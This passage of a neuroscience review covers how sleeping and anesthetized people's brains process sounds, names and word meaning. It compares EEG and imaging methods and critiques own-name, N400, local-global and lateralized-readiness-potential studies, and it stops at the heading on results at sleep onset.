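# Processing of Sounds and Meaning in Sleeping and Anesthetized People Without Connected Experience

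## Sleep, anesthesia and the difference between processing a sound and experiencing it

Sounds still reach the brain during sleep and change its activity. For decades researchers have played tones, names and sentences to people who were asleep, sedated or under general anesthesia, and have found brain responses that depend on what the sound is and sometimes on what a word means. These people usually give no sign of noticing the sounds, and most report nothing about them afterwards. Anesthesiologists care about this because they need to know whether a motionless patient is experiencing the operation. Consciousness researchers care because it may reveal how much a brain can do with a stimulus that the person does not experience.

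Kouider, Andrillon and colleagues (2014), in *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain*, had volunteers sort spoken words by pressing a button with one hand for animals and the other for objects, and kept playing words as they fell asleep. When a sleeper heard an animal name such as "cat", activity over the motor areas shifted toward the side that controls the hand for animals, though the hand stayed still. In a second experiment, volunteers sorted real words from made-up ones, and afterward they could not tell the items played during their sleep from items they had never heard. Kouider and colleagues ran the memory test only in this second experiment, so a summary that says the brain prepares a hand response to "cat" and the sleeper remembers nothing combines results from two experiments.

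Cases like this raise two questions: how far the brain processes a word, from sound to meaning to action, and whether the person experiences it. Answering one does not settle the other. Kouider and colleagues cite earlier work with awake people, in which written words and numbers activated the motor cortex even when the viewers were not conscious of seeing them. Preparing a hand movement is therefore weak evidence that the sleeper consciously heard anything.

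### Experience, responsiveness and memory

Consciousness, in this literature, means having any experience at all. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, divide it by where the experience comes from. In connected experience, present stimuli shape what a person experiences, as when she hears a voice because somebody in the room is talking. In disconnected experience, as in most dreams, the person experiences something that the surroundings do not drive. Unconsciousness is the absence of experience. An unconscious person is also disconnected from the surroundings, so calling someone "disconnected" does not specify whether they are dreaming or experiencing nothing.

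Responsiveness means an observable reaction to a stimulus or a command. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, a paper mainly about patients with brain injuries, uses a framework by Sanders and colleagues that distinguishes consciousness, connectedness to the environment and responsiveness. Its clearest example is the rare surgical patient who is aware of the operation but cannot move because of muscle-relaxing drugs, so the staff mistake paralysis for unconsciousness. Anesthesiologists can look for such cases with the isolated forearm technique, in which a tourniquet keeps the muscle relaxant out of one arm and someone asks the patient to move that hand. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. Results varied considerably between the studies, and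 another estimate, for the moments after a painful stimulus, is around 5%.

People can also sometimes respond during sleep. In *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*, Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023) asked napping volunteers to classify what they heard by frowning or smiling, and found accurate responses during sleep.

*Consciousness and Anesthesia* (Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi, 2008) points out that some anesthetics block working memory at doses near the threshold for unconsciousness, so a patient may fail to respond because he has already forgotten what to do. Much lower doses cause profound amnesia. In the largest studies reviewed in *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026), only 0.1% to 0.4% of patients recalled being aware during surgery, far below the rates of hand movement in isolated-forearm studies. The patients and drugs differ, so the comparison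 is rough, but it fits the idea that some people experience part of an operation and then forget it.

These distinctions are hard to apply in practice. Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, classed a volunteer as connected if he kept answering a recorded request, and as disconnected if he stopped answering and later reported nothing from outside. A man who heard the request, could not move and then forgot it would be classed as disconnected. Only 40 of the 65 volunteers who became unresponsive on the three drugs discussed below gave an interview. Scheinin and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a volunteer as aware only if he described something real that he could not have expected. Three people did so, two after anesthesia and one after N2 sleep. A person who heard only the test sentences that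 he knew were coming might not have met that standard.

### The stages of sleep

Technicians usually score sleep in 30-second stretches, using the EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp), eye movements and muscle tone. In relaxed wakefulness with the eyes closed, the EEG shows a steady alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) over the back of the head. In N1, the lightest stage of sleep, slower theta waves of roughly 4 to 7 Hz replace the alpha rhythm, and the eyes roll slowly from side to side. Brief, sharp vertex waves may also appear over the top of the head. N1 complicates research on this subject because some awareness and responsiveness may survive in it.

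The signatures of N2 are sleep spindles, which are bursts of roughly 11 to 16 Hz lasting half a second to a second, and K-complexes, which are single large waves that occur spontaneously or after a sound. In N3, or deep sleep, slow waves of 0.5 to 2 Hz and at least 75 microvolts fill a fifth or more of the 30-second stretch. During these waves, cortical neurons alternate between firing and silence. REM sleep has low-voltage, mixed-frequency activity closer to that of wakefulness, rapid eye movements and slack muscles. Because the body is nearly paralyzed, a failure to move reveals very little about what the sleeper is experiencing. Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, put N1 at 5% to 10% of sleep, N2 at about half, N3 at about 20% and REM sleep at 20% to 25%, with less deep sleep in older people.

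People dream in all of these stages. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) found that people report dreams after about 85% of awakenings from REM sleep and 40% to 60% of awakenings from non-REM sleep. REM dreams tend to be more vivid and detailed, though the short dreams of N1 can be as vivid and strange, and toward morning REM and non-REM dreams may be impossible to tell apart. Some people wake up sure that they experienced something but unable to say what, which is called a "white dream."

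Studies disagree about whether experience becomes less common as non-REM sleep deepens. In Wong and colleagues' database of 2,643 awakenings of 505 people, reports of experience became less likely in deeper sleep. Scheinin and colleagues found the reverse: people reported experiences in 58% of interviews after N1, 66% after N2 and 83% after N3. However, they counted white dreams as experiences and scanned only 14 people in N3, all of whom had gone at least 30 hours without sleep. The larger database seems the better guide to the trend.

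Even so, the traditional label "unconscious" is not justified for N3 sleep. In *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) object to applying the same label to deep anesthesia, because both behavior and later reports can mislead. A person who reports no experience may have had one and forgotten it.

### Sedation and general anesthesia

According to the review *General Anesthesia*, clinicians want an anesthetized patient to be unaware of the surroundings, recall nothing afterwards, show a limited stress response to injury and not move. They usually achieve this with a mixture of drugs. Sedation requires less medication, and a sedated person may be drowsy but still answer. In experiments, researchers define the line between the two. Scheinin and colleagues played ten sentences at each dose and asked volunteers to press a left or right handle according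 to whether the last word made sense. They defined "moderate sedation" as the last dose at which a volunteer still responded, and "unresponsive" as no presses at all.

Propofol, an intravenous anesthetic, strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) describes recordings from the mouse thalamus, which relays sensory signals. Propofol enlarged and prolonged inhibitory currents there, and the relay cells fired less in response to input. In the human brain, propofol weakens links among frontal, parietal and thalamic regions but leaves lower-level auditory networks fairly intact.

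Sevoflurane, an inhaled vapor, also strengthens inhibition through GABA receptors and acts on other targets. Vapors of this class produce an EEG broadly like propofol's, with slow waves and a regular alpha rhythm. Kordas reports that under isoflurane, a closely related vapor, cells in the rat thalamus still responded when a whisker moved, but high concentrations shortened a sustained response to a brief burst at the start.

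Dexmedetomidine works differently, by activating alpha-2 adrenergic receptors, which reduces the release of noradrenaline, a transmitter that promotes wakefulness. Chauhan and Khan note that the EEG shows spindles and slow waves much like those of non-REM sleep. A lightly sedated person remains easy to rouse. Scheinin and colleagues held the infusion steady at the level where each volunteer had stopped responding while they called his name or shook his shoulder. This roused 13 of 19 men on propofol and 16 of 20 on dexmedetomidine. When the experimenters left them alone again, 15 of the men on dexmedetomidine became unresponsive again, compared with two on propofol.

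People's reports of experience under anesthesia depend heavily on how and when researchers ask for them. Kantonen and colleagues chose doses meant to make half of each group unresponsive, and 15 of 18 people on dexmedetomidine reported dreamlike experiences, compared with 4 of 11 on propofol and 5 of 11 on sevoflurane. But when Scheinin and colleagues woke volunteers while the drug was still running, people reported experiences in 80% of interviews with both propofol and dexmedetomidine. The rates are much lower in ordinary surgery. Sikka and colleagues give 3% to 8% as typical of large clinical trials, compared with 40% to 80% in many experiments, and suspect that differences in method explain the gap.

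Ketamine, which mainly blocks NMDA receptors for the neurotransmitter glutamate, doesn't fit this pattern well. People given ketamine can become completely unresponsive while their cortex stays highly active, and they often describe long, vivid dreams afterwards.

### The route of a spoken word

A spoken word starts as vibration in the air. Hair cells in the inner ear turn the vibration into nerve impulses, which the auditory nerve carries to the brainstem. Within about ten milliseconds, the signal has passed through several relay stations in the brainstem that extract features such as timing and direction. It then reaches the medial geniculate body, the part of the thalamus that handles hearing. The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes on nearly all sensory information except smell. For this reason, the long-standing thalamic gating hypothesis proposes that the thalamus is where sensation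 is blocked during sleep.

The signal goes from the thalamus to the primary auditory cortex, on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, where the earliest responses appear about 15 to 30 milliseconds after the sound starts. Neighboring areas pick out the features of speech, such as consonants and vowels, over the next 100 to 200 milliseconds. Recognizing the word and retrieving its meaning involve a wider network that includes much of the temporal lobe and parts of the parietal and lower frontal lobes, mostly in the left hemisphere for right-handed people. A word takes several hundred milliseconds to pronounce, so this processing begins before the word ends.

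When a task assigns animal words to one hand, the brain must also classify "cat" as an animal, select that hand, and prepare the movement in premotor and motor cortex before sending a command down the spinal cord. These stages overlap, and signals also travel backward, from language areas to auditory cortex and from cortex to thalamus, so it is a simplification to say that a word gets "as far as" a particular stage.

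Dividing the processing of a sound into stages is useful because different stages leave different traces. A response in the auditory cortex shows only that the sound reached it. If the response changes with the relation between two words, and the sounds are otherwise alike, the brain has processed some of their meaning. If the brain prepares to move the correct hand for a word the person never practiced, it has also applied the rule of the task.

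### What the recording methods detect

EEG electrodes record the summed voltage of very large numbers of cortical neurons that are active together, and they track changes from one millisecond to the next. The skull blurs the signal, so EEG locates a source only roughly, and it detects little from deep structures such as the thalamus. Chauhan and Khan give an example from ketamine research, in which a routine recording from the forehead does not pick up a rhythm near 3 Hz toward the back and midline of the brain.

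An evoked potential is the average EEG response to many presentations of a stimulus. Researchers need the average because the response to a single word is usually a few microvolts, and the slow waves of N3 alone exceed 75. Over many trials the unrelated activity cancels out. Much of the evidence on sleep and anesthesia comes from a handful of these measures:

- The N400 peaks around 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word does not fit its context.
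- The P300 is a late, widespread response that many researchers link to noticing a stimulus.
- The lateralized readiness potential is a difference between the two motor cortices that shows which hand is getting ready. Kouider and colleagues used this one.

For continuous speech, researchers often measure speech tracking instead, which is how closely brain activity follows the changing loudness or structure of the voice. In all these cases, averaging can hide differences between individual responses. A small average response may mean that every word had a small effect, or that a few words had a large one, perhaps when the sleeper partly woke.

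Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It can locate activity to within a few millimeters, even deep in the brain, but the blood response lags by several seconds and the scanner is loud, which complicates studies of sleep and sound. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to map blood flow or sugar use, and it is even slower. Each image that Kantonen and colleagues made reflects about 40 minutes of brain activity, which is enough to compare two states but too slow to follow a word. The two kinds of scan can complement each other. In Akeju and Loggia's *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness*, PET showed reduced activity in the thalamus and parts of the cortex, while functional MRI showed that communication had broken down between the thalamus and cortex but not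 among cortical regions.

Electrodes inside the brain get closest to the neurons, and the finest ones register the firing of single cells. Surgeons implant electrodes in some people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and these patients may agree to hear sounds while they sleep or as an anesthetic takes hold. Kordas cites recordings under propofol in which cortical neurons kept firing, but only during limited phases of a slow rhythm, so their activity became fragmented without stopping. The method is limited because doctors choose the electrode sites for medical reasons, which leaves most of the brain unrecorded, and because the patients have a brain disorder and often take medication for it.

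None of these methods measures experience directly. Chauhan and Khan describe a systematic comparison of resting EEG measures in which no proposed sign of unresponsiveness was specific to consciousness. To learn whether a sleeper heard a word, researchers still rely mostly on what the person says on waking. Wong and colleagues call such reports the gold standard of dream research but note that the sleeper has to wake up to give one, may be confused or drowsy at the time, and forgets more with every minute.

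## Brain responses to names, unexpected words and broken patterns during sleep

In the simplest studies of sound and sleep, the sleeper has no task. Experimenters play names, sentences or short runs of sounds during a night's sleep or a nap, record the EEG, and average the responses to each kind of stimulus. If the averages differ, the sleeping brain must have registered some difference between the stimuli, but it is harder to work out which one.

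### What a difference between two averages shows

Suppose every word produces the same small response, while the rest of the EEG varies at random from one trial to the next. Averaging *n* trials keeps the response and divides the random part by √*n*. If the background varies by about 20 microvolts, averaging 50 trials reduces it to about 2.8. Subtracting one such average from another combines their noise to about 4 microvolts, which is as large as many of the effects researchers are looking for. Fifty trials from one sleeper are therefore weak evidence, but averaging across 15 sleepers reduces the uncertainty to about 1 microvolt.

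The two sets of sounds also have to be comparable. A name recorded slightly louder than another may evoke a larger response whatever it means. Neurons also respond less to a repeated sound, an effect called adaptation, so a rare sound can get a larger response because the neurons tuned to it have adapted less. Careful experiments use the same recordings in both conditions, or at least match the sounds for length and for how often they occur.

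Finally, when responses of equal size arrive at different times, their peaks and troughs partly cancel and the average looks small.

### The sleeper's own name

In 1960 Oswald, Taylor and Treisman played sleepers a tape of names that included their own. Cobb, Evans and colleagues (1965) report in *Specific motor response during sleep to sleep-administered meaningful suggestion* that the sleepers picked out their own name by clenching a hand, by a change in the electrical properties of the skin, or by a K-complex in the EEG. They could also pick out an arbitrary name. This became harder in deeper sleep but remained possible in stages with many slow waves. The response to the arbitrary name suggests that a sound can acquire importance shortly before sleep and keep it afterward. These sleepers were not purely passive, since some of them responded with the hand.

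The K-complex makes almost all later findings harder to interpret. According to the review *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States*, a sound in N2 sleep can trigger this response, a large negative wave at about 500 to 600 milliseconds followed by a positive one. Electrodes inside the brain show that neurons across much of the cortex stop firing together during the negative wave. The K-complex is therefore not an enlarged version of a waking response such as the P300, although the two overlap in time. A sound also seems to trigger either a full K-complex or none at all.

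Averaging across trials can make a difference in how often K-complexes occur look like a difference in their size. If every K-complex measures 100 microvolts, and one name triggers a K-complex on 30% of trials and another name on 20%, the averages will differ by 10 microvolts even though the K-complexes are identical. The review therefore recommends separating trials with and without K-complexes when testing whether the brain still distinguishes between stimuli.

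In *A differential brain response to the subject's own name persists during sleep* (1999), Perrin, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues played ten adults their own name and seven other first names. All the names had two syllables and came equally often, in random order. When the volunteers were awake, their own name produced a larger positive wave at about 500 milliseconds, even if they were only listening. In N2 sleep, every name evoked K-complexes. The late part of the wave was the same for all names, but the early part, especially a positive peak at about 600 milliseconds, was larger for the sleeper's own name. This difference is hard to explain by more frequent K-complexes, which should have enlarged the late part too. In REM sleep, a wave at about 550 milliseconds appeared only after the sleeper's own name, and Perrin and colleagues regarded it as the equivalent of the waking P300.

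Functional MRI shows roughly where such differences arise. *Auditory processing across the sleep-wake cycle* (Portas, Krakow and colleagues, 2000) combined fMRI with EEG and found that sounds activated the auditory cortex, thalamus and caudate nucleus during both wakefulness and non-REM sleep. During sleep, the response was weaker in the thalamus and in parts of the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Emotionally significant sounds, such as the person's name, activated the left amygdala and left prefrontal cortex more than neutral sounds did.

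K-complexes could contribute to that frontal activity, so it may not reflect further analysis of the name. In *Interplay between spontaneous and induced brain activity*, another study with EEG and functional MRI, plain tones that set off a K-complex produced stronger activity in the auditory cortex and activated distant frontal areas, in a pattern like a slow wave's. A tone has no personal significance, so frontal activity during non-REM sleep does not by itself show that the brain has worked out what a sound means to the sleeper.

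Later studies agree that the sleeping brain distinguishes between names, but they differ on the direction of the difference. *Sleep-Specific Processing of Auditory Stimuli Is Reflected by Alpha and Sigma Oscillations* reports stronger rhythmic responses to a person's own name in N1 and N2, but stronger responses to another name in N3. *Alpha Reactivity to Complex Sounds Differs during REM Sleep and Wakefulness*, a study of 36 people, reports that hearing their own name lowered the alpha rhythm in wakefulness and raised it in REM sleep. A reversed response still counts as discrimination, but it is a poor reason to assume that the sleeping brain processes the name as the waking brain does, only more weakly.

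The brain also doesn't need to process meaning to tell a person's own name from other names. People have heard their own name many thousands of times, and the brain could match its sound against a stored pattern and treat a match as important. It doesn't have to retrieve a category to respond to a first name, such as "animal" for "cat". Experiments with voices show this more clearly, because the speaker's identity can affect a sleeper's response regardless of the word spoken.

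### Familiar and unfamiliar voices

In *Continued Evaluation of Environmental Stimuli in the Absence of Consciousness*, Blume, del Giudice and colleagues (2017) played sleepers their own name and unfamiliar names, spoken by someone they knew or by a stranger. The brain responded differently to the two voices in REM sleep and every stage of non-REM sleep, and the stranger's voice tended to evoke the larger response. They proposed that the sleeping brain stays in a "sentinel processing mode", monitoring the surroundings for anything that might matter.

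Ameen, Heib and colleagues (2022), in *The Brain Selectively Tunes to Unfamiliar Voices during Sleep*, reanalyzed the same data, so the two papers report one experiment. The 17 sleepers heard three names, each spoken by a familiar and an unfamiliar voice, and each of these six recordings played 690 times over a full night. In N2 and N3, the unfamiliar voice triggered more K-complexes than the familiar one, and more microarousals, which are brief shifts toward faster EEG activity. The difference in K-complexes appeared between 100 and 800 milliseconds after the name began, often before the speaker had finished saying it. The sounds did not reduce the time spent in deep sleep.

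K-complexes to the stranger's voice became less frequent in the second half of the night, while those to the familiar voice did not change. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the sleeping brain learned that the stranger posed no threat. Adaptation to the sound of the voice might produce the same decline. The familiar voice was repeated just as often without a decline, but the response to it may already have been too small to fall much further.

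The same paper illustrates the timing problem. Among trials with a K-complex, the average wave was larger for the stranger's voice. Ameen and colleagues found that individual K-complexes were equally large for both voices, but the stranger's voice triggered them at more consistent times, so they canceled less in the average. On trials without a K-complex, the averaged responses to the two voices did not differ, but activity between 1 and 4 Hz was still stronger after the stranger's voice. The abstract's conclusion that the differences disappear completely without K-complexes is therefore too strong.

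Neither the number of K-complexes nor the number of microarousals depended on whether the name was the sleeper's own. This conflicts less with the results of Perrin and colleagues than it seems to, because Ameen and colleagues counted K-complexes and measured their main peaks, while Perrin and colleagues found their own-name effect in the earlier part of the K-complex and found the late part identical for all names. The conflict with Blume and colleagues is more serious, since Ameen and colleagues found no difference between a sleeper's own name and other names in any stage of sleep. One possible reason is that each sleeper heard each "unfamiliar" name well over a thousand times, which made those names more familiar. Ameen and colleagues suggest another reason, that sleep may weaken the long-range connections the brain needs to process a name as a word while sparing simpler analysis of the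 voice. That would not explain why Perrin and colleagues found an effect.

### Words that do not fit

The N400 is a more direct test of meaning. In the simplest version, researchers compare responses to the second word in unrelated pairs, such as "dog" and "stone", and related pairs, such as "dog" and "cat". According to *The N400 and Late Positive Complex (LPC) Effects*, the effect with word pairs can arise without attention, so it might survive in sleep. The same paper attributes the effect in full sentences to controlled processing, so sentences are the harder test.

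The early studies in sleep, by Brualla and colleagues (1998) and by Perrin, Bastuji and Garcia-Larrea (2002), used word pairs and found signs that the sleeping brain processed the meaning of what it heard. In *ERPs and contextual semantic discrimination*, Ibáñez and colleagues (2006) wrote 108 sentences that each gave a definition with two attributes, and ended them with words that fitted to four different degrees. The size of the N400-like response varied with the degree of fit, both in people who were awake and in people asleep at night. A graded response is better evidence that the brain processed meaning than a simple difference, because a general reaction to anything odd would be less likely to produce it. However, different people took part in the waking and sleeping experiments, so it is hard to say how sleep changed the response in any one person.

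Daltrozzo, Claude and colleagues (2012), in *Working Memory Is Partially Preserved during Sleep*, recorded the same 15 people in wakefulness, N2 and REM sleep. They took 50 French sentences with predictable endings and swapped the final words to create 1,100 sentences that ended in nonsense. An English version might end a sentence about posting a letter with "violin" instead of "envelope". The same words ended both kinds of sentence, so the sound of the final word alone could not explain a difference in the response.

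In quiet, words that did not fit the sentence produced a larger N400 in both stages of sleep. The effect came at about 400 to 700 milliseconds, later than in wakefulness. Daltrozzo and colleagues had discarded trials with large K-complexes, so extra K-complexes after these words are unlikely to explain the effect. They did not study N3, because playing sentences in that stage nearly always woke the sleepers or moved them into lighter sleep.

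Daltrozzo and colleagues also varied how much of the sentence a listener had to remember. In some sentences, the three words before the ending were enough to make the ending absurd, while others required about five. With moderate background noise, the N400 effect in sleep weakened for the sentences that required more words, though in wakefulness it was present for both kinds. They concluded that working memory for speech continues in sleep with a smaller capacity. A simpler explanation is that awake listeners in a pilot study had found the endings of the longer type less absurd, and a weaker mismatch might be the first to disappear in noise. The response would still depend on meaning under either explanation.

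Repetition is a more worrying problem. Each sensible sentence occurred 22 times and each nonsensical one only once, so a brain that had simply learned the sound of the repeated sentences could have reacted to any new combination of opening and ending without understanding either. Daltrozzo and colleagues looked for effects of repetition by comparing the waking responses of people tested before sleep with those of people tested after it, and found no difference. But both groups heard the sensible sentences many times and the nonsensical ones once, so the comparison does not rule out this explanation. The evidence that the brain processes sentence meaning in N2 and REM sleep is reasonably good, but it would be much stronger if the effect persisted when both kinds of sentence were repeated equally often.

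### The local-global test

Other experiments test whether the sleeping brain can learn a new pattern and detect when a sound breaks it. The traditional method is to repeat one tone and occasionally replace it with another. Awake listeners respond with a mismatch negativity, a negative wave at about 100 to 250 milliseconds, and then often with a P300. The review *Automatic Sensory Predictions* describes a rough consensus from the 1990s that both responses appear in REM sleep but not in N2, though some studies found otherwise. Because the odd tone differs from its neighbors and is also rare and unexpected, it is unclear which of these properties the brain has detected.

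The local-global test separates a change within a short sequence from a break in a rule that spans many sequences. Each sequence contains five sounds. If A and B are two different sounds, the experimenter plays two types of block:

| Block | Frequent sequence (80%) | Rare sequence (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| First type | A A A A A | A A A A B |
| Second type | A A A A B | A A A A A |

In the first type of block, a listener might hear AAAAA four times and then AAAAB. The final B differs from the four sounds before it, and the whole sequence is also unusual for the block. In the second type, nearly every sequence ends in B, so the B soon becomes routine and AAAAA is the unexpected sequence, even though its five sounds are identical. To detect that AAAAA is unexpected, the brain has to remember the pattern of earlier sequences over several seconds.

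To measure the local effect, researchers compare all AAAAB sequences with all AAAAA sequences. Each kind is frequent in one type of block and rare in the other. To measure the global effect, they compare all rare sequences with all frequent ones. The rare and frequent groups each contain both AAAAB and AAAAA sequences, so the difference depends on the block's rule.

Strauss, Sitta and colleagues (2015), in *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep*, ran this test with French vowels during a morning nap, after limiting volunteers to four hours of sleep the night before. They combined EEG with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents and gave a clearer signal in this study. Volunteers were asked to press a button whenever they noticed a rare sequence, including during the nap. Of the 31 recruits, 19 provided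 usable data in N2 and 9 in REM sleep. The study did not cover N3.

The global effect was large in wakefulness, with a P300 and widespread activity from about 250 milliseconds until the analysis ended at 700 milliseconds. In N1 it persisted while people kept pressing the button and vanished once they stopped. Strauss and colleagues found no such response in N2 or REM sleep. They also trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell two kinds of trials apart, on the N2 recordings, but it could not distinguish rare sequences from frequent ones.

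The local effect partly persisted in N2 sleep. In wakefulness it had three parts: a response before 100 milliseconds, a sharp peak at about 150, and a later response after 200. The early and late parts remained in N2, but the middle peak disappeared. A classifier trained on waking data worked in N2 for the early and late periods but failed completely at the time of the middle peak. A classifier trained on sleep data could still distinguish AAAAB from AAAAA in that period, so the sleeping brain was responding differently to the two sequences, but through a different pattern of activity than in wakefulness.

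Strauss and colleagues suspected that the missing peak reflected prediction and the surviving parts reflected adaptation. They tested this by playing alternating sounds to 11 new volunteers. After many sequences of ABABA, a listener expects the alternation to continue, but ABABB repeats B instead. Prediction can produce a larger response to the final B, but adaptation cannot, because the neurons that respond to B have just fired. Awake volunteers showed a single peak at about 150 milliseconds, the one that had vanished in the first experiment. In N2 sleep, there was no detectable difference between the responses to ABABA and ABABB.

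The result is clean, but a study of 11 people cannot rule out a much weaker prediction signal. The conference poster *Expectation And Surprise In The Sleeping Brain* (2024) provides some independent support. The experimenters left out tones at either predictable or unpredictable points, and the brain's response differed between the two in wakefulness but not in N2 or REM sleep. It also differed in N3, possibly because slow waves had synchronized with the regular tones. *Sedation Modulates Frontotemporal Predictive Coding Circuits and the Double Surprise Acceleration Effect* reports weaker interaction between frontal and temporal regions during the local-global test under propofol sedation.

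Earlier studies had found small P300-like waves in sleep. Strauss and colleagues suggest that some of these were delayed responses to a local change, or appeared because loud sounds had briefly woken the sleepers. This may explain some of the earlier findings, but it fits Perrin and colleagues' results in REM sleep less well, because the sleepers' own names were presented no less often than any other name.

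During N2 sleep, the brain still responded briefly to breaks in the global rule if volunteers had already heard the vowel sequences while awake. This response started within the first 50 milliseconds and ended before 200. New sequences introduced during N2 produced no such response. The brain may have stored a familiar run of five vowels somewhat like a word, so that it could recognize the run as a unit without working out the rule again.

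### Do stored facts survive better than new rules?

This evidence could be reconciled if the sleeping brain cannot learn a new rule but can still compare what it hears with knowledge it already has. Strauss and Dehaene (2019) tested this directly by playing sleepers correct sums and errors such as "two plus two is nine", which any adult can detect without effort. Attentive waking listeners responded to the errors with an N400 followed by a P600, a later positive wave often linked to reanalysis, but sleepers showed neither response.

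Some small differences between responses to correct and incorrect sums remained in sleep, so sleepers still had some access to the knowledge. These differences did not resemble the responses of attentive listeners or those of people who were awake but not attending, who, like the sleepers, showed no N400 or P600. If even a waking brain needs attention to produce an N400 to a wrong sum, arithmetic is a harder test than a pair of related words, and the missing N400 in sleep does not show that all access to meaning has failed. The arithmetic result is harder to reconcile with Daltrozzo and colleagues' results for sentences, which also seem to require more than automatic association.

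Sleep stage explains little of the disagreement, because the sentence and local-global studies both covered N2 and REM sleep. K-complexes don't explain much of it either, because Strauss and colleagues excluded them from their N2 data, as did Daltrozzo and colleagues. The difference in task seems more important. The brain has to learn the global rule from the statistics of a single block and remember it across silent gaps, whereas a sentence lasts two or three seconds and draws on associations the listener has used for years. Training may also help. Listeners heard the sensible sentences many times, and in N2, only the vowel sequences that volunteers had practiced awake produced any global response.

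In the sentence study, roughly 50 trials per condition from 15 people are enough to detect an effect of ordinary size, but with so many combinations of noise, sentence length and sleep stage, some findings could be due to chance. The 19 people tested in N2 are enough to show that a P300 of waking size is missing there, especially as the classifiers failed too. The REM sleep data come from only nine people and are much weaker evidence of absence. Methods also vary between laboratories, and *Methodological considerations related to sleep paradigm using event related potentials* (2008) notes that studies of this kind often lack clear rules. None of these studies played both sentences and local-global sequences to the same sleepers, which would be the most direct way to compare them.

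The loss of the P300, a brain response that some researchers treat as a sign of conscious noticing, is also weak evidence about whether sleepers prepare actions. Strauss and colleagues' volunteers used only one hand, so the researchers could not calculate a lateralized readiness potential, the measure Kouider and colleagues had used to find hand preparation in sleepers. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that a sleeping brain might begin to prepare a response automatically even when the response to the global rule is gone.

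## Word-sorting tasks continued into sleep

Playing sounds to a passive sleeper can show that the brain tells them apart, but not whether it can use the difference to choose an action. Testing that requires a task. Researchers can't explain one to a sleeping person, so they start it while the person is awake and play more words after the person falls asleep. Kouider and colleagues expected the task to continue into sleep because practice can make a classification automatic and less reliant on the prefrontal cortex, which sleep suppresses particularly strongly.

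### Sorting animals and objects

In the first experiment, which used words for animals and objects, 18 volunteers sat in a reclining chair in a dark room with their eyes closed and were allowed to fall asleep. They heard a word every 6 to 9 seconds. Some volunteers pressed the right-hand button for animals, and others pressed the left-hand button. While awake, they heard the same list of words repeatedly. Once a volunteer had stopped responding for at least two minutes and the EEG showed sleep, the experimenters switched to a new list of 48 words.

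The researchers needed words the volunteers had not sorted before, because someone who has pressed the right-hand button for "cat" many times may come to link the sound of the word directly with that hand. Hearing "cat" could then activate the motor cortex even if the brain did not access the word's meaning. A new word has no such link, so to prepare the correct hand, the brain has to work out that the word names an animal and then apply the rule.

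Kouider and colleagues counted volunteers as asleep only when the alpha rhythm had disappeared and signs such as slow eye movements, vertex waves, K-complexes or spindles were present. Afterward, two scorers who did not know the experimental conditions checked the recordings trial by trial. They discarded trials close to any arousal, including microarousals of less than three seconds, which affected about 12% of trials. The researchers also excluded the 14% of trials with the new list on which volunteers pressed a button, usually during a microarousal.

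### Calculating the lateralized readiness potential

The sleepers' hands stayed still on the remaining trials, so the researchers had to look for the choice in the EEG. Electrode C3 sits over the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and C4 sits over the right motor cortex, which controls the left hand. When a person prepares to move one hand, the voltage over the opposite motor cortex becomes more negative. According to the book chapter *The lateralized readiness potential*, researchers have also used this signal to detect responses that people begin to prepare but never make, which is what the sleep researchers hoped to find.

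The calculation combines words that call for the right hand with words that call for the left. The software tutorial *Lateralised Readiness Potential* gives the standard formula:

LRP = ½ × [(C3 − C4) for right-hand words + (C4 − C3) for left-hand words]

Each bracket takes the voltage at the electrode on the opposite side from the correct hand and subtracts the voltage at the electrode on the same side. The result is negative if the brain is preparing to move the correct hand.

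One subtraction is not enough, as an example with invented voltages shows. Suppose the voltage after every word is +4 microvolts at C3 and +2 microvolts at C4, perhaps because the skull is thinner on one side. Suppose also that preparing to move a hand lowers the voltage over the opposite motor cortex by 1 microvolt.

| Invented example | C3 | C4 | Opposite side minus same side |
|---|---|---|---|
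| Right-hand words | +3 | +2 | C3 − C4 = +1 |
| Left-hand words | +4 | +1 | C4 − C3 = −3 |

The right-hand words alone give +1, which looks like preparation of the wrong hand. The left-hand words alone give −3, three times the true effect. Their average is −1, which is correct. In general, if the fixed difference between the hemispheres is *h* and the effect of preparation is *m*, the two rows give *h* − *m* and −*h* − *m*, which average to −*m* because *h* cancels. With no preparation, the rows would give +2 and −2, which average to zero.

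This calculation cancels only differences that are the same for both hands. If animal names produced more activity on the left side of the brain than object names did, the calculation would not remove that difference from one person's data. The difference would push the result in one direction for volunteers who sorted animals with the right hand and in the other direction for those who used the left. It would therefore cancel across the group, which is why the assignment of hands varied between volunteers.

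Eimer (1998), in *The lateralized readiness potential as an on-line measure of central response activation*, warns that the double subtraction cannot always separate motor preparation from other activity that is stronger on one side. This happened in two experiments on how the position of a stimulus affects the choice of hand. It is less of a concern in word sorting, because a spoken word has no left or right position that matches the hand. The method also assumes that the two hemispheres are mirror images. Simulations in *Brain symmetry and topographic analysis of lateralized event-related potentials* (2003) show errors of about 10% in the map of the signal across the scalp when the active area lies in a somewhat different place on each side. Such an error could distort the signal but should not create one where the brain responds identically to both kinds of word.

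### Results at sleep onset and in N2

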